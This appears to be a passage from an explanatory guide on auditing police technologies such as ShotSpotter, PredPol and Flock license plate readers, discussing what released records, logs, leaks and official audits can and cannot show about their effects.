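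SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* criticizes the work for having no peer review, methodology document or statistical tests, and for ignoring the seasons. The complaint about seasons applies to the 4.2-minute figure, which compares the six months before the shutdown with the six months after, but not to the researchers' second comparison, which uses the same nine months of each year. That comparison finds an improvement of 2.36 minutes in beats that had sensors and 1.10 minutes in beats that did not. The difference, about a minute and a quarter, is a fairer estimate of the effect than 4.2 minutes.

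Even that could have other causes, since beats with slow responses have more room to improve and Chicago was expanding its violence prevention programs at the time. According to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026), Vargas told a city council committee that the study was not meant to "establish definitive causation." The company also argued that Vargas should have examined response times to reports of gunfire. Vargas answered that the city had bought the technology to reduce crime in general.

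The crime figures are weaker evidence than the response times. Homicide fell by 33.6% in beats that police had designated as hot spots and by 63.2% in areas with Peacekeepers, a program that trains residents to prevent violence. Because these large falls occurred across overlapping parts of the city, the drop where sensors had been is weak evidence of the sensors' effect. It is still evidence against the prediction that removing them would cause a surge in killings.

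The project has posted its data and code, so SoundThinking or anyone else can rerun the comparison with other dates or measures. Auditors who want a firmer answer about cause need a longer record. A federally funded team studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City using more than 15 years of data on crime, calls to police and enforcement. In Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, one team member calls the study the largest evaluation of the technology so far and concludes that the research supports Chicago's decision to cancel ShotSpotter.

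## What released records can and cannot establish

Vargas had response times and crime counts for every police beat in Chicago, but still told the city council committee that the study could not prove the effects of ending ShotSpotter. Most auditors have much less, often a contract or a single log, and the kind of record they have limits what they can claim.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
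|---|---|---|
| Contract, policy or manual | What the agency bought, and on what terms | Whether officers used it or followed the rules |
| Use log | Who searched, when, and for what stated reason | The officer's real reason, or what the search led to |
| Result log | What the software flagged | Whether the flag was right, or whether anyone acted on it |
| Outputs linked to outcomes | How often flags matched recorded events | Whether the software changed what happened |

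None of these records alone is enough to show that software harmed anyone. To show harm, an auditor needs evidence that the software flagged a person or place, that an officer acted because of the flag, and that the officer would have acted differently without it.

In Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol predicted an assault at the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex, 3,276 times in 614 days, or about five times a day, according to The Markup (2021). The company said the predictions repeated because the police had set up too many shifts. Department data show 31 arrests at the complex over the same period, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. Nobody outside the department knows whether police sent any officers there because of the predictions. The records support the claim that police paid for software that repeatedly predicted assaults at the complex, but not the claim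 that the software caused any of the arrests.

### Agencies that refuse

Agencies that release records may differ from those that refuse. A department that checks its officers' searches every week, for example, has less reason to avoid questions about misuse. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, asked more than 30 law enforcement agencies in the state how they prevent misuse of license plate readers, and 23 responded. One of them, West Jordan, said it audits its system weekly. The agencies that didn't respond may have weaker safeguards, or they may have been too busy to reply.

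An auditor can't know what the missing agencies would have shown, but can work out the two extremes. Suppose that the three PredPol departments that answered Brauneis and Goodman were the only evidence on some feature, such as a written rule about when to patrol a predicted area, and that two of the three had it. If none of the other eight departments had the rule, the true share among the eleven would be 2/11, or 18%. If all eight had it, the share would be 10/11, or 91%. In general, if an auditor asks n agencies, r answer and k of those have the feature:

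k/n ≤ true share ≤ (k + n − r)/n

The width of the range is (n − r)/n, the share of agencies that didn't answer. More documents from the three cooperative departments would not narrow it. Unlike a margin of error, the range requires no assumption about why the other eight refused. It applies only to these eleven departments, not to every department that used PredPol.

Agencies can differ widely in which records they release. Reporters at The Markup asked 43 agencies for records of arrests, stops and uses of force. Eleven supplied arrest data and five supplied data on force. The reporters then compared the neighborhoods that PredPol targeted most with the whole city or county. They separately compared arrest rates by race, using figures that departments voluntarily report to the FBI.

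| Finding | Agencies | With usable data | Where it held | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written rule (invented example) | 11 | 3 | 2 | 18% to 91% |
| More force per resident in the most-targeted areas | 43 | 5 | 3 | 7% to 95% |
| More arrests per resident in the most-targeted areas | 43 | 11 | 11 | 26% to 100% |
| Higher arrest rate for Black than white residents | 38 | 29 | 26 | 68% to 92% |

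A wide range can still support a claim that depends on only one end of it. The arrest data show that the pattern held in at least a quarter of the agencies asked, which is enough to answer the objection that it is a local oddity. A legislator who thinks every department should have the written rule needs to know only that one lacks it, and the three replies would establish that. But neither the arrest data nor the three replies can support a claim about "most" departments. The range for force is so wide that the auditor should name the three places instead.

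The FBI figures give the narrowest range because police can't withhold what they have already published. An agency's reason for refusing can also help narrow the range. Many agencies denied The Markup's requests for patrol data, saying they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer open the files. That reason has little to do with what the data would have shown, so an auditor might treat those agencies as similar to the ones that answered. Assuming this about an agency that refused without explanation would be riskier. A careful report would give the full range first, then the narrower one and the assumption behind it.

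The reporters also concentrated on agencies in places where the predictions disproportionately targeted Black, Latino or low-income neighborhoods, so even complete answers from all 43 agencies would not describe PredPol's typical customer.

### Logs that look complete

In November 2025 a detective in Tooele County, Utah, looked up the car of the estranged husband of a woman he was seeing. He entered the number of a closed case to run the search, then viewed 20 records of where cameras had detected the car. KSL learned this from an internal affairs file. In a use log, the search would have looked routine unless an auditor had checked the case's status as well as its number.

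Logs can also be misleading about who a search was for, because they record only the searching officer's agency, not who received the results. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), a report by a citizens' panel that examines local government in California, uses the term "side-sharing" for searches like those that local police ran for ICE. The panel found no current sharing with agencies outside the state, but it relied partly on logs that would not have revealed side-sharing. San Francisco's police did find improper searches by users at a California state agency during a routine audit of their own Flock network, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*.

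An almost empty log is hard to interpret because records may be missing or software use may have been low. Plainfield's patrol file was so sparse that The Markup at first assumed it was incomplete and set it aside, until officials explained how little officers had used the software.

Coding rules also remove information. Plainfield recorded only the most serious offense in each incident, so a burglary that ended in a killing was recorded as a murder, and a correct prediction of that burglary would have counted as a mistake.

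### Police data as a measure of crime

Critics object to judging COMPAS by arrests because arrests reflect policing as well as crime. This objection applies most strongly to drug offenses, which victims rarely report. In Homewood, Alabama, police arrested Black people for cannabis possession at 50 times the rate of white people, according to The Markup, although a national survey finds similar drug use among all races. An auditor who tested a drug-crime prediction program against Homewood's arrests would mostly be testing whether it could predict the police department's choices.

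Crime reports from the public have a milder form of the same problem. The federal report on unreported crime that The Markup cites also found that white victims of violent crime were less likely than Black or Hispanic victims to tell the police. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 assaults, and residents report 50 in one and 35 in the other. Software trained on the reports will rank the first neighborhood as more dangerous. Its predictions will look accurate if an auditor checks them against later reports, because those reports have the same gap.

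PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, defended the extra predictions in poor and minority neighborhoods by saying that residents there reported more crime. That may be true, and it would explain why the software chose those areas, but it doesn't show how much actual crime differed between neighborhoods.

The best remedy is a comparison with data that the police did not produce. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime data from Oakland and compared the result with survey data on drug use. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods, although the surveys showed similar drug use across races. Their test did not use predictions that any department had received, so it is evidence about the algorithm but not about what happened in cities that bought the program.

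### Changing software and missing comparisons

An audit describes the software as it was when the agency created the records. In early 2025, California agencies could still share their Flock cameras nationwide. Flock turned that option off by default in February and removed it in March, according to the San Mateo grand jury. In June it blocked new sharing arrangements with agencies in other states. An auditor who combined logs from the whole year would be mixing records made under different sharing rules.

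Vendors can also dismiss an old error rate by saying that the product has improved. New York's police changed the section on unequal effects in their face recognition policy in November 2023 to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology," according to the revision history in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026). The improvement may be real, but outsiders would need results from the newer version to check it. Requesters should ask for version numbers and the dates of updates and settings changes, then analyze each period separately.

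Records of what officers did with software rarely show what they would have done without it. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts that plate readers in police cars issued in August and September 2025. It attributes 337 stolen vehicle recoveries and 74 arrests to those alerts. Police would probably have found some of those cars anyway, after a parking complaint or a call from a neighbor, but the alert data don't show how many.

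Los Angeles introduced its roof-mounted cameras in stages, which allows a partial comparison. The Newton police division received them first, and the rest had them by March 2026. An auditor could request monthly theft figures and compare Newton with the divisions that were still waiting. But the department chose Newton because vehicle thefts there were rising. Thefts often fall after a sudden rise even without intervention, so this comparison could credit the cameras with a drop that would have happened anyway. It would be fairer to compare Newton with other divisions where thefts had risen just as fast.

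A study's findings can also depend on what it compares. PredPol's founders compared the software with human analysts in Los Angeles and reported about the same arrest rate for people of color under both. A later study in Indianapolis, led by one of the founders, compared groups of residents and estimated that the software would have brought Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. Both findings could be right, since human analysts may send patrols to the same neighborhoods as the software. The Los Angeles result would matter more to a city deciding whether to replace its analysts, and the Indianapolis result to a resident who objects to the patrols.

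### Disclosure in criminal cases

Defendants can sometimes get evidence that isn't available through a public records request. As Abebe and colleagues explain, prosecutors must share certain information with the defense, and defense lawyers can subpoena a software developer for material that the prosecution doesn't have. Before trial, a lawyer can ask the judge to exclude the software's output as unreliable, and in many courts the judge may consider the software's known or potential error rate. At trial, the lawyer can cross-examine prosecution witnesses who rely on the output.

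A defendant would benefit most from being able to run the program. Abebe and colleagues propose that the defense choose test inputs that resemble the case and the kind of error that matters to the client. For a DNA program, the lawyer might test mixtures with the same number of contributors as the case sample and count how often the program wrongly included an innocent person. In a 2016 case, two leading DNA programs reached different conclusions about the same sample.

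Auditing police software through criminal cases works only when the software's output becomes evidence. A prediction that sent a patrol car to a street may never come up in court, even if the patrol led to the arrest. Defense lawyers also have a duty to their client rather than to the public, so what they learn may stay in the case file.

### Inspectors general and city auditors

Official auditors can see unredacted records and question the people who made them. The Los Angeles inspector general found 161 alerts in which the officer confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly but the car turned out not to be stolen. These made up nearly a third of the 498 alerts that ended either this way or with a recovered car. The hot list was wrong, which the department blamed on late updates by other police agencies and by owners, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent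 People*. A requester with only the plate images would have seen that the readings were accurate, but not that the hot list was wrong.

404 Media's headline goes further than this finding, which counts alerts rather than traffic stops. Department policy requires officers to try to catch such mistakes before stopping anyone, and some may have done so. The inspector general could not easily settle the matter because the department does not fully or accurately record what officers do after an alert. The lack of any recorded action on 4,575 of 5,911 plates may therefore partly reflect missing entries.

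The department's own inspector general also asked for any agreement governing Flock's access to plate data from Axon's cameras, and the department could not produce one. This is much stronger evidence that no agreement exists than the same answer to a journalist, who may suspect a poor search.

Internal audits can also supply the total number of searches, a figure outsiders often lack. Abusaid (2026) reported in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* that Atlanta audited 115,578 Flock searches and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further review. The true rate of misuse could be lower, because some flagged searches may be innocent, or higher, if some officers gave believable false reasons as the detective in Utah did.

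City auditors can check figures that requesters have to take on trust. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) concluded that the police had generally reported accurate numbers about their plate readers, though some data were missing or late. In Minnesota, state law requires an independent audit of police plate readers every two years. The Minneapolis City Auditor's Office logged in to the system itself for its *Minneapolis Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Program Report* (2026) and found that the police had complied with the law. The law covers how police classify, use, share and delete the data, not how often the cameras misread plates, so compliance isn't evidence that the readings are accurate. The auditors also found that the police had never requested outside assessments of the vendor's controls.

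Official audits can be slow and easy to ignore. The Minneapolis report appeared in February 2026 and covered 2023 and 2024. In 2020 California's state auditor told the Los Angeles police to put data safeguards into their plate-reader contracts, and six years later the inspector general made the same recommendation. This time the department let its Flock contract expire.

### Published inventories

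A requester has to know a tool exists before asking about it. New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. The list on NYPD's *POST Act* page includes drone detection systems and tools for extracting data from digital devices, and the police updated these policies in February 2026. Anyone can use the list to write a precise request for contracts or logs, even for tools that have never been in the news.

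An inventory that groups different tools together may not show which ones a department has. The city's inspector general for the police found in 2022, and again in 2024, that the department had grouped distinct tools under the same policy, according to City & State (2024). One was Digidog, a four-legged robot, and readers of the list could not have told that the police had bought it. The city amended the act in 2025, and the police revised their policies to comply. Even a complete list would contain only the department's own description of each tool, without data to test that description.

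### Leaks

The leaked PredPol files covered departments that would have refused a request. Reporters found a page on the Los Angeles police website that linked to the company's unsecured storage, and downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. They kept 5.9 million from 38 American agencies. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four jurisdictions and most Latino residents in seven. Agencies could not avoid this comparison by refusing a request, but at least one apparent customer, Lakewood, Washington, was missing from the files.

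The files came with no explanation of their contents. MacDonald objected that data for at least 20 departments included "zombie reports," which the company had generated for internal tests after the departments stopped using the software. The reporters had already confirmed each department's dates of use through the department, contracts or news reports, and discarded predictions outside those dates. Otherwise, they would have counted predictions that no officer received.

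The company has since secured its storage, so nobody can repeat or update the analysis from the same source. The leaked predictions named places rather than people. A similar leak of people's risk scores would expose everyone on the list, and the journalists who found it would have to decide for themselves what to redact.
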